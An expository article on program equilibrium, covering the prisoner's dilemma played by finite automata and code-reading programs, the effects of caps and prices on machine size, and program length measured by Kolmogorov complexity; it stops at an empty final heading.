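# Program equilibrium and games played by programs of bounded size

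## Strategies written as programs: the basic setting

In a program game, each player writes a program that picks an action, rather than picking the action directly as in ordinary game theory. Economists and computer scientists began studying such games in the 1980s, at first mostly to model decision makers with limited memory and computing power. Later work was motivated by actual software. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) cited the bidding agents that already acted for eBay's users.

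Two changes to the rules make these games interesting. The rules may cap the size of the programs, which removes some of the players' strategies. They may also let each program read the other's code, so that a player can make a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment, such as "cooperate if the other program cooperates with this one". Either change can produce cooperation where the standard theory predicts none, though by different mechanisms.

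### The prisoner's dilemma and its equilibrium

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it and added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, using the numbers that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls traditional.

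| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. (They also cannot do better than 3 each by taking turns to exploit one another, since 5 and 0 average to 2.5.)

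A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could defect and get 5.

Players may also randomise. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, defined a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium once players may mix. In the prisoner's dilemma mixing is no help. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player expects

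3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q),

and any increase in p makes this smaller.

The same formula gives the threat point, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who makes the best reply. The best reply to any q is p = 0, which earns 1 + 4q. This payoff is lowest when the opponent sets q = 0, so the threat point is 1.

In some games it matters whether the punisher may randomise. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player must choose one side, the first player's best reply wins 1, but if the second player tosses the coin, no reply does better than 0 on average. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* uses separate symbols for these two values, though they coincide in the prisoner's dilemma. Matching pennies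 also shows why Nash's theorem needs mixed strategies, since whichever sides the players show, one of them would rather have shown the other.

### Repetition and the last round

In a repeated game the same players meet for many rounds and remember what happened, so a strategy has to specify an action after every possible history. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 30. But nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a player who expects the other to cooperate to the end does better by defecting in that round, for a total of 32. Both players can work this out. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and both defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Game theorists call this reasoning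 backward induction.

Critics object that the argument has each player go on trusting the other's rationality even after seeing moves that no rational player would make. The objection is fair, but we can show without that assumption that every equilibrium of the game with a known last round leads to defection in every round. If two strategies produce any cooperation in the ten rounds, there is a last round in which someone cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. This gains the player 1 or 2 in that round and loses nothing afterward, because both players were already going to defect in the later rounds, for 1 each, and a player who always defects earns at least 1 a round. The player therefore does better by switching, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium.

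Real people do not play like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. Neyman offers limits on the complexity of strategies as one explanation for this mismatch.

The induction starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply when there isn't one. Suppose the players repeat the game forever, care about their long-run average payoff, and both follow the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A player who deviates gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, so their long-run average drops from 3 to at most 1. The same threat can sustain unequal arrangements. For example, the players could repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice and then only the first cooperates. The first player averages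 2 and the second 11/3. Both averages are above 1, so neither player gains by deviating, and the arrangement is an equilibrium.

The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that every feasible payoff at or above each player's threat point can arise in equilibrium. A payoff is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of the game's outcomes. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It is weak as a prediction because it rules out so little. Permanent defection, permanent cooperation and most outcomes in between can all arise in equilibrium.

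### Two kinds of program game

In a program game, each player submits a program that picks the player's action in an ordinary game, called the base game. The programs are the strategies, and Nash's definition of equilibrium applies without change. Tennenholtz insisted that the set of allowed programs be fixed beforehand, since an equilibrium is a claim about every deviation open to a player. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) spells out the rest of the construction for two players. Each program runs with the other as its input, and the resulting pair of actions determines the payoffs in the base game.

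The input that programs receive makes a large difference. A history-reading program plays a repeated game and receives only the past moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments for such programs around 1980. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) reports that each entrant played every other entrant and a clone of itself, for 200 rounds in the first tournament and a random number in the second. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It did extremely well on total payoff, although its rule prevents it from ever outscoring its opponent in an individual match.

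The simplest model of a history-reading program is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action and specifies which state follows each of the opponent's possible moves. Tit for tat needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects, and the opponent's last move selects between them. The grim strategy also needs two, but it never leaves the defecting state once it enters. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) shows that a strategy that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives needs four. Two machines with m and n states have only m × n possible pairs of states, and a repeated pair leads to the same continuation, so their play must eventually fall into a cycle of at most m × n rounds. Their long-run average payoff is therefore always well defined.

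van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, explain that players normally can't punish each other in a one-shot game, because punishment requires a later meeting. A code-reading program receives its opponent's source code, so even in a single round it can respond to what it finds there before either side has acted. Howard imagined a tournament of masked players who never recognise one another as individuals but can perceive how their opponents think.

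A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game between programs that read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium of the base game remains a program equilibrium if each player submits the program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium action. Two programs that always defect are thus a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Code-reading can add cooperative equilibria, but it cannot by itself eliminate mutual defection.

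The two kinds of game developed separately. Aumann had suggested finite automata for repeated games, and Marschak and McGuire had proposed them in unpublished notes as a model of bounded rationality, before anyone had strong results. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that even a very high cap on complexity can sustain cooperation despite a known last round. Rubinstein reduced a player's payoff for each state its automaton used, instead of capping the number of states, and found that even a tiny reduction rules out many of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

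Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of players who carry their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) on their foreheads. An unpublished 1984 paper by R. P. McAfee described a program that recognises its own text and cooperates only with copies of itself. Howard arrived at the same program independently and published a BASIC listing of it, learning of McAfee's paper just before his article went to press. Sixteen years after Howard's article, Tennenholtz named program equilibrium and proved a folk theorem for games played only once.

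### Programs that never answer

Unlike automata, programs that read each other's code can get stuck in an infinite regress. The natural way for a program to predict its opponent's move is to simulate the opponent. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever reaches an answer. The game then has no payoffs, so the rules have to cover this case.

One option is to admit only programs that are sure to halt. Tennenholtz allowed no loops, which guarantees that every program halts, and gave anyone who submitted a malformed program a payoff worse than any in the base game. Duclaux and colleagues required every allowed program to halt against every other allowed program. Howard required programs to answer within a fixed number of steps.

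In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allows arbitrary programs but discounts their payoffs according to running time. A program that takes t steps keeps a fraction δ^t of its payoff, for some δ slightly below 1, and a program that never answers gets nothing. If only one program answers, it receives the highest payoff its action could have earned, discounted for its own running time. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12 for current computers. A billion steps then reduce the payoff by about a tenth of one percent, and a trillion steps reduce it by nearly two thirds. With the payoffs in the table, stalling is never better than defecting promptly, because a prompt defection always earns something.

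### What "size" means

Researchers measure the size of a program in three main ways. For automata, they count states. Rubinstein, who used this measure, called it "fairly naive" and noted that other measures might account for the complexity of the rules for moving between states. For general programs, they measure the length of the code in bits or characters. A strategy's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed language. For programs that reason about their opponents, the scarce resource is usually effort, which researchers can measure by running time or by proof budget, the maximum length of proof a program will search before giving up.

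These measures can differ greatly for the same strategy. To play "cooperate for a million rounds, then defect forever", an automaton needs a separate state for each of the million cooperative rounds, because the number of rounds left is different in each, and one more state for the defection. A program in an ordinary language needs only a counter and the number one million, which fits in 20 bits. A program that searches for proofs can also be short but require an infeasible amount of computation. Raising its proof budget from a thousand characters to a million adds only three digits to its text, but the number of candidate proofs becomes too large for any computer to check one by one. A claim that a result holds "for small programs" therefore needs to specify which measure it uses.

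### How much a cap removes

To see how severe a cap is, count the strategies in a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds. It is enough to consider strategies that depend on the opponent's moves alone, since a player with a deterministic strategy can always reconstruct its own past moves. Neyman calls these reduced strategies. Before round one the opponent has done nothing, so there is one situation to provide for. Before round two there are two, before round three there are four, and before round t there are 2^(t − 1). The total is

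1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T − 1) = 2^T − 1.

A strategy chooses one of two actions in each of 2^T − 1 situations, so a game of T rounds has 2^(2^T − 1) strategies. There are 2 strategies for one round, 8 for two, 128 for three, and 2^1023, or roughly 9 × 10^307, for ten.

A ten-round strategy is in effect a list of 1,023 yes-or-no answers, which takes 1,023 bits to write out. Some strategies, such as tit for tat, have a much shorter description, but most do not, because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2^k strings of exactly k bits, and hence fewer than 2^(n + 1) programs of at most n bits. A cap of 1,000 bits, only 23 fewer than the full list takes, leaves fewer than 2^1001 programs to express 2^1023 strategies, so fewer than one strategy in four million has a program within the cap. The choice of programming language can change which strategies have short programs, but this limit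 applies in every language. A typical twenty-round strategy takes over a million bits. For a hundred rounds, as Neyman remarks, just writing down the number of strategies would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

A cap on the number of states similarly limits the number of possible machines. With m states, there are 2^m ways to assign the actions and m^(2m) ways to assign the transitions, so ten states allow at most about 10^23 machines, compared with some 10^307 strategies for ten rounds.

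A cap on states or code length leaves each player a finite set of programs. The program game is therefore finite, so by Nash's theorem it has at least one equilibrium, possibly one in which the players choose their programs at random. Games with unlimited strategy sets may have no equilibrium. In an example from Fortnow, two players each name an integer, and the larger number earns 100, while a tie earns each player 50. No equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies, because whatever one player does, the other can name a number large enough to win almost always. If the rules forbid numbers above a million, both players name a million and neither can gain by switching. The prisoner's dilemma, however, has an equilibrium with or without a cap, because two programs that always defect form one.

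The number of strategies a cap rules out does not determine how much it changes play. Nearly all of the 2^1023 strategies are arbitrary tables of answers that no player would need, while tit for tat and the grim strategy need only two states each. But a player who wants to cooperate for most of a long game and defect just before a known end has to keep track of the round, which requires more states. Backward induction relies on such late defections being available.

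## What a cap or a price on machine size does to repeated games

A cap on the number of states can prevent late defections, and a price on states can make them unprofitable. But the price also applies to states that a player keeps only as a threat, and players who drop those states to avoid the price can no longer sustain cooperation.

### Tit for tat and the grim strategy as machines

An automaton for the prisoner's dilemma has four parts: a finite set of states, a start state, an action function f that assigns "cooperate" or "defect" to each state, and a transition function g that gives the next state for each pair of current state and opponent's move. The machine's only memory is its current state. In round one it plays the action assigned to its start state. If it is in state q and the opponent plays b, it moves to state g(q, b) and plays f(g(q, b)) in the next round.

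| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | c (start) | cooperate | c | d |
| | d | defect | c | d |
| Grim | c (start) | cooperate | c | d |
| | d | defect | d | d |

The two machines differ only in where the defecting state leads after the opponent cooperates.

The size of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest machine that plays it. To find this number without designing a machine, Neyman counts the different ways the strategy can continue after the histories it allows. Tit for tat can continue in only two ways, one that opens with cooperation and one that opens with defection. A strategy that waits until round 100 to defect continues differently after each number of rounds played.

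### Counting to the last round

In a game of T rounds against an opponent who cooperates as long as the other side does, a machine needs at least T states to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and defect in the last one. With fewer, it would be in the same state in some round s and a later round t. Since the opponent cooperates in every round, the machine's actions would then repeat every t − s rounds from round s onward. Its action in round T would be the same as its action t − s rounds earlier, which is impossible because it defects only in round T. T states are also enough, since the machine can be a chain of T − 1 cooperating states followed by one defecting state.

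The same reasoning shows that a machine that first defects in round k needs at least k states. If the opponent plays grim for 100 rounds, a player who first defects in round k earns 3 in each of the k − 1 earlier rounds, 5 in round k, and at most 1 in each of the remaining 100 − k rounds. The total is at most 102 + 2k.

| First defection | States needed | Best total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
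| never | 1 | 300 |
| round 97 | 97 | 296 |
| round 98 | 98 | 298 |
| round 99 | 99 | 300 |
| round 100 | 100 | 302 |

A deviator with 98 states gets at most 298 points, less than the 300 it would get by cooperating throughout. With 99 states it can only match the 300, and it needs 100 states to do better. So two grim machines are an equilibrium of the 100-round game under any cap from 2 to 99 states. Randomising between machines doesn't help a deviator, because a mixture earns an average of the totals in the table.

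Tit for tat is easier to exploit, because it cooperates again as soon as the other machine does. A 50-state machine that cooperates for 49 rounds, defects once and then starts over earns 301 against it. Compared with steady cooperation, the defection in round 50 gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, but the defection in round 100 gains 2 and the game ends before tit for tat can respond. No machine with fewer than 50 states earns more than 300 against tit for tat, so two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium only if the cap is at most 49 states.

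Neyman also considers a different limit on memory, where players see only the last m rounds, including their own moves. Such a player can play grim with m = 1, by cooperating only if both sides cooperated in the previous round. A player with m = 98 cannot wait until round 100 to defect, because after steady cooperation rounds 99 and 100 look the same. This is true even though a strategy that uses 98 rounds of history can need as many as 4^98 states, about 10^59.

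### Cooperation between machines that can count

If the cap is T states or more, players never cooperate in an equilibrium where each picks a single machine. With T states a player can play any fixed sequence of T moves, so the last player to cooperate could always gain by defecting from that round on, just as in the unrestricted game. To sustain cooperation, the players have to choose their machines at random, in a way that makes the opponent use states for something other than counting rounds.

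Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls Neyman's solution "a password to heaven". The machines use so many states on an opening string of moves that they have too few left to identify the point near the end where defection would increase their payoff.

In a simplified version, the game lasts 10,000 rounds. Each player starts by playing a string of ten moves, picked at random from 1,024 strings. The players then cooperate, except that in ten rounds of every hundred each must play back the string it received. Any mistake triggers permanent defection. A machine needs about 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 states to track which string it received and where it is in the hundred-round cycle. That is ten times what a simple counter would need for the whole game. But to identify the last cycle, the machine would have to store the string and also count all 10,000 rounds,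 which takes about ten million states. A machine capped at just above 102,400 states can't store the string and count every round.

A player could cheat by preparing for fewer strings. Counting to the end for just one string takes about 9,900 extra states, which the player can free by forgetting 99 of the others. The player gains 2 points if that one string comes up, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024. But with probability 99 in 1,024, the player receives a forgotten string, almost certainly fails the first test, and loses about 2 points a round for nearly 10,000 rounds. The expected loss is therefore far larger than the expected gain.

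Actual proofs need more care, such as making all the strings equally profitable so that the players are willing to randomise. According to the University of Illinois course slides *Rationality and Complexity*, the players in Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's 1994 proof begin by exchanging "business cards" and later have to play back a bit-by-bit combination of the two cards.

Neyman's 1985 paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, contains the original theorem. For every positive integer k there is a length T₀ such that, if the game has T ≥ T₀ rounds and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some mixed equilibrium gives each player an average within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. The theorem does not give a value for T₀, but if a million rounds is enough for k = 10, the caps can be anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states and each player's average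 in that equilibrium is at least 2.9.

Later versions cover other games and larger caps. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the result to two-player games in general, for target payoffs that come from a single pair of actions, such as mutual cooperation. Neyman's *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (1998) covers the full range of payoffs in the folk theorem. The caps may grow faster than any fixed power of T but must grow more slowly than an exponential, so that the logarithm of the cap becomes negligible compared with T. The password construction suggests why the limit is there. Filling m states takes strings of roughly log₂ m moves. If m is exponential in T, the strings take up a fixed share of the game, however long it is, leaving less time for cooperation.

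Capping only one player can be enough to sustain cooperation until the last round, as the 100-round game shows. Suppose the first player can have at most 97 states and plays grim, while the second has no cap. The second player cooperates for 99 rounds, defects in the last, and responds to any earlier defection by defecting for good. This earns 302, the most anyone can get against grim. The first player earns 297 and would earn more by first defecting after round 97, but that takes more than 97 states. Defecting earlier brings at most 296. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and backward induction stops after one step because the first player doesn't have enough states to take the next.

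This equilibrium requires the capped player to accept a small loss at the end, which is not possible in every game. In one of Neyman's examples, the first player can always secure 1 but can never get more. The opponent gets 3 under a certain arrangement and 4 by abusing it, and the abuse leaves the first player with 0. If the first player accepted even one round of abuse, its average would fall below 1. Once the opponent has 2^T states, the only equilibrium payoff is 1 for each player. Neyman's theorem excludes such games by requiring some feasible outcome that leaves the player with the smaller machine strictly above its threat point.

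Caps that are exponential in T no longer matter. A game of T rounds has 2^T − 1 possible situations, and a machine with one state for each can play any strategy. The players are therefore back in the unrestricted game and always defect. For 100 rounds, such a machine needs about 1.3 × 10^30 states. For a million rounds, the number of states has about 301,000 digits, so even a cap of 10^60 is very restrictive.

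Mor and Rosenschein object in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that an equilibrium is fragile if it requires players to follow a pattern so complicated that it uses all their machines' states. A little noise would make it collapse. This seems right for caps above T. In the simplified version above, a player who misreads one move of the opening string plays back the wrong string and triggers permanent defection.

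Their alternative is to limit computing time. The game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and if either player fails to move during a tick, both get nothing for that tick. A player has time in one tick to check whether the opponent cooperated, which takes one elementary comparison, but not to check a counter against N, which takes about log₂ N comparisons. A player who checks the counter therefore misses a move, and a grim opponent punishes this like a defection. With the usual payoffs, the player loses at least 3 points trying to gain 2. This removes the need for passwords, but the equilibrium still uses grim, so one misread move would end cooperation here too.

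### Paying for states

In Rubinstein's 1986 model, players use machines of any size to repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever. They care first about their long-run average payoff. If two machines earn the same average, a player prefers the one with fewer states. Rubinstein presents this as the limiting case of a tiny fee per period for every state in the machine, including states it never uses. Since the fee is vanishingly small, a player would add any number of states for the slightest gain in average payoff.

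Two grim machines are no longer an equilibrium under these preferences. When they meet, they cooperate forever and neither enters its defecting state. Either player can therefore drop that state and earn the same average payoff with a one-state machine that always cooperates. The other player then does better by always defecting. Two tit-for-tat machines fail for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the unused state to social institutions and human abilities, which people readily discard if they don't use them regularly.

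His solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, requires that neither player wants to switch machines at any point during play. Each player then keeps only states that the machine goes on visiting forever, so any punishment must use states that also occur in ordinary play.

Under this requirement, mutual cooperation cannot occur even as part of a repeating cycle. The argument starts from how players save on states. Suppose one player cooperates in two successive rounds while the other switches from cooperation to defection. The first player may be using two states to tell these rounds apart, but one is enough, because the machine can stay in that state after seeing cooperation and leave it after seeing defection. Neither player can have such a saving available in equilibrium, so both must always change their actions at the same time. At this stage of the argument, a cycle can still mix mutual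 cooperation with mutual defection, or it can alternate between rounds in which only the first player defects and rounds in which only the second does, but it cannot combine the two patterns. This already excludes the unequal arrangement in which both cooperate twice and then only the first player cooperates.

Now suppose the cycle is three rounds of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection, which averages 2.2 points per round. A player who defects in the third cooperative round gets 5 instead of 3. The opponent's machine can respond only by moving to one of its five states, and the harshest is the first of the two defecting rounds. Play was about to go there anyway, so the defector gains 2 points in every cycle and goes unpunished. The same is true of any cycle that mixes mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Some round in the cycle is the worst one for a player to start from.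 The round before it must be cooperative, because if it were mutual defection, starting there would be even worse. A player can therefore defect in that cooperative round without being punished. If the cycle consists only of cooperation, the machines have no defecting states to punish with.

Players can still take turns exploiting each other. Rubinstein describes a machine with two states, Take and Give. In Take it defects, and it moves to Give only after the opponent cooperates. In Give it cooperates, then moves to Take whatever the opponent does. If one player starts in Take and the other in Give, each earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, for an average of 2.5. A player who refuses to cooperate keeps the opponent in Take and averages 1. Each machine keeps using both states, so neither player can drop one without losing payoff. With the usual payoffs, Rubinstein's result allows only permanent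 defection, where each player earns 1, and arrangements like this one, where the two averages add up to 5 and each is above 1.

### How little the price leaves

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, dropped the requirement that players never want to change machines partway through. In their model, a player chooses a machine at the start and keeps it, so a state is worth having even if the machine uses it only once. This makes mutual cooperation possible again, provided the players begin by showing that they can punish.

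In Rubinstein's illustration, both players use a machine that starts in a state called Showoff, where it defects. It moves to a cooperative state only if the opponent defects too, and it returns to Showoff if the opponent later defects. A player who dropped the Showoff state would never reach the cooperative phase. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 in this example. If it is 5, one Showoff state isn't enough, because a machine that always defects would alternate between 1 and 5, averaging 3, the same as sustained cooperation, with one fewer state. With two Showoff states, constant defection earns 1, 1 and 5 in turn, averaging 7/3, and the cooperative pair is an equilibrium with three states each.

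Most of the outcomes in the folk theorem are still excluded. Against a machine with m states, a player never needs more than m states for a best reply, because it only has to choose an action for each of the opponent's states. In equilibrium, both machines must therefore have the same number of states. The argument about free counting still applies, so the players must change their actions at the same time. Rubinstein and Abreu conclude that in symmetric games with two actions, every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix.

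In the prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem allows every pair of average payoffs in a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). Even an infinitesimal price on machine size leaves only two crossing line segments within it, from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and from (4, 1) to (1, 4). Rubinstein and Abreu call this a "striking discontinuity".

### Bringing the folk theorem back

Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, trace the restriction to two assumptions. One is that players will add any number of states to raise their average payoff, however slightly, so a deviator can use a huge machine for a tiny gain. The other is that each player settles on a single machine. In their model, a player's utility is the long-run average payoff minus c times the number of states, and players may randomise among machines of the same size. In the limit as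 c and the total penalty for the machines' size shrink toward zero, every feasible payoff strictly above both players' threat points can arise in equilibrium.

Their example has a cycle of six rounds. Both players defect in one round and cooperate in two, and in the other three the first player cooperates while the second defects. With the usual payoffs, the players average 7/6 and 11/3, a point well off the cross. Play starts with k³ rounds of mutual defection, followed by a "babbling" phase of about 2k² rounds, in which blocks of mutual cooperation and blocks of mutual defection alternate. The six-round cycle then begins and repeats forever.

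The machines need fewer states because they reuse some from the babbling phase to play the cycle. The opponent makes different moves in the two phases, so a reused state has to accept either move, and the opponent could exploit this without triggering punishment. But each player chooses at random which states to reuse, so an opponent who wants to exploit them has to search among roughly k possibilities. Each wrong guess restarts the game with k³ rounds of defection, which take about k³ more states to get through. The search therefore needs a machine with about k⁴ states, compared with about k³ for the honest machine. For suitable values of c, the honest machine is small enough to be worth using, but the searching machine is too large. If extra states were free, the search would be profitable, so the construction fails under Rubinstein's preferences.

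This requires both changes. With a small cost per state but no randomising, the equilibrium payoffs stay on the cross. Hernández and Solan show, in a game with three actions, that randomising without a real cost adds some payoffs, but they do not know the full set of equilibrium payoffs in that case.

The machines in this proof are huge. For the six-round cycle, with a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, Hernández and Solan require c to lie between 12/k⁴ and a number just below 1/(24k³). No c satisfies both bounds unless k exceeds 288, at which point each machine has roughly 25 million states. A tighter proof might allow smaller machines. Still, the theorem mainly shows that Rubinstein and Abreu's restriction depends on how they modelled the price, and is hard to see as a description of how anyone would play.

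*Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen 2010) keeps the same price on machine size but changes how players respond to it. In a "lean equilibrium", no player can switch to a simpler machine and still leave the pair of machines an equilibrium in payoffs alone. Players therefore don't simplify their machines if doing so would give the opponent a reason to deviate.

Two grim machines pass this test. The only one-state machine that earns as much against grim is the one that always cooperates. Switching to it would give the opponent a reason to defect, so the player keeps the defecting state. Every equilibrium in Rubinstein and Abreu's sense is also lean, and any ordinary equilibrium can be simplified step by step until it is lean.

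Chen's rule also restores some of the unequal arrangements. One is the earlier cycle in which both players cooperate twice and then only the first cooperates. The first player's machine cooperates in all three rounds, so a single state would produce the same moves. But a machine with fewer than three states for the cycle cannot track its position in it, and the opponent can then defect more often than once in three rounds. A careful player therefore keeps all three states. For this result, Chen does not count states used only for permanent punishment.

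Whether players would be this careful depends on what the opponent can find out. If both choose their machines once and in secret, neither learns that the other has dropped a threat, so keeping one makes a machine larger for no benefit. Chen's rule makes more sense if players revise their machines over time and eventually discover that a threat is missing.

### A price in a game with a known end

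A price on memory can also support cooperation. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Halpern and Pass consider a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds in which players are charged for memory. However low the price, two players who use tit for tat are in equilibrium if the game is long enough, because the memory needed to keep count until the last round costs more than a player gains by defecting in it. This requires that the small amount of memory tit for tat needs carry no extra charge. Otherwise a player would save by cooperating unconditionally, as in Rubinstein's model.

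The machine with two Showoff states avoids this difficulty because it uses all of its states. Suppose two such machines play 100 rounds and each player pays a fixed number of points per state. The machines defect twice and then cooperate 98 times, so each earns 296 points before paying for its three states. The only way to earn more is to defect in round 100 as well. This adds 2 points but requires 99 states, which is 96 more, so it isn't worthwhile if a state costs more than 2/96 of a point, or about 0.02. Machines with one or two states earn at most 232. The two three-state machines are therefore an equilibrium for any price between about 0.02 and 32 points per state, although the same game without a price has no equilibrium with any cooperation. In a game of T rounds the lower limit is 2/(T − 4), which falls below any given price once the game is long enough.

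In a game with a known end, a cap and a price can both add cooperative equilibria, because both discourage players from counting to the last round. An infinitely repeated game has no last round. A cap of two states still allows grim, and players lose nothing by keeping its punishment. But under a price, however small, a player who looks only at their own payoff drops the punishment, and most of the equilibria that depended on it disappear.

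## Program length as the limit for general computers

The results about capped automata depend on automata being inefficient at counting. An ordinary computer can count a million rounds with 20 bits, so a cap on program length would have to work differently from a cap on states to stop players from defecting at the end.

The standard model of a general computer is the Turing machine. It has a finite control unit, much like an automaton, and an unlimited tape on which it can read and write symbols. The tape lets it play strategies that no automaton can. One example, from *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017), is to defect whenever the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated. In an infinitely repeated game, the difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so no fixed number of states can track it, but a program for the strategy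 takes only a few lines.

The word "state" also means something different for Turing machines. An automaton's states are its entire memory, but a Turing machine uses its tape as memory, and its states make up its program. Capping the number of states therefore in effect caps the length of the program. A machine with s states and two tape symbols has 2s instructions, one for each pair of state and symbol. Each instruction specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move in, and either a next state or a halt, so the whole program takes about 2s × log₂(4(s + 1)) bits, or roughly 1,730 bits for 100 states.

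### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a strategy, applies to both numbers and strings. The table compares this length with the states and memory that four strategies need. The last column omits the fixed instructions that each strategy needs regardless of its numbers.

| Strategy | States | Bits of memory | Bits of code, apart from fixed instructions |
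|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate until round 1,000,000, then defect | 1,000,000 | 20 | at most 20 |
| Cooperate until round 2^1000, then defect | 2^1000 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| Play a fixed list of a million moves with no pattern | about 1,000,000 | 20 | about 1,000,000 |

The third strategy may have a shorter description than the second, because a program can store the exponent 1000 in 10 bits and compute the power. The last strategy needs very little memory, only enough to keep its place in the list, but its code has to contain the list.

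Few numbers have short descriptions like this, just as few strategies have short programs. Of the numbers up to a million, at most about one in a thousand has a description shorter than 10 bits.

Which numbers have short descriptions depends on the language. Many programming languages accept "1e6" for one million, which is three characters, while 742,193 takes six. In a language without that notation, one million takes seven characters, one more than 742,193. The invariance theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that any object's complexity differs by at most c bits between them. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. Hu (2008), in *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, therefore calls the measure absolute only "within a constant".

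If an object's complexity is a million bits, a 10,000-bit interpreter changes that figure by at most one percent. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee when programs are capped at 1,000 bits, because the interpreter alone exceeds the cap. Someone could even design a language in which a single character means "cooperate until round 1,000,000, then defect". The rules therefore need to fix the language as well for a small cap to be a meaningful limit.

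It is easy to check that a program is within a length cap, but no general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a given task. If a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a slightly longer one could go through the numbers in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That second program would be a description of the number shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the number's complexity. So a rule-maker can show that a strategy fits under the cap by exhibiting a program, but often cannot prove that a strategy doesn't fit.

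### Naming the last round

Suppose the players submit deterministic programs for a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds, and the programs receive the past moves but not T. As in the 100-round example with automata, a player facing grim gains by defecting only if it first defects in the last round. A program that does this contains a description of T, because we can recover T by running the program against an opponent that always cooperates and counting the rounds until it defects. The program's length is therefore at least the Kolmogorov complexity of T, minus a constant for the counting routine.

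If the cap allows grim but excludes every program that identifies T, two grim programs are an equilibrium and the players cooperate in every round. The range of such caps is narrow for code, whereas for automata any cap from 2 to T − 1 states works. Adding the number T to grim's code takes at most about log₂ T bits, plus a constant for the instruction that uses it. In a game of a million rounds, a cap that exceeds the length of grim by 20 bits plus that constant therefore allows a program that identifies T.

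A limit on program length can also affect games with similar numbers of rounds very differently. Counting the rounds is always harder for an automaton in a longer game, but a program in a language that accepts the notation "1e6" may identify the last round more easily in a game of 1,000,000 rounds than in one of 742,193. If the rules supply the number of rounds, T, as an input, the same short instruction ("defect if this is the last round") works for every T, so a cap on length can no longer separate honest programs from late defectors.

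### Cooperation when counting is cheap

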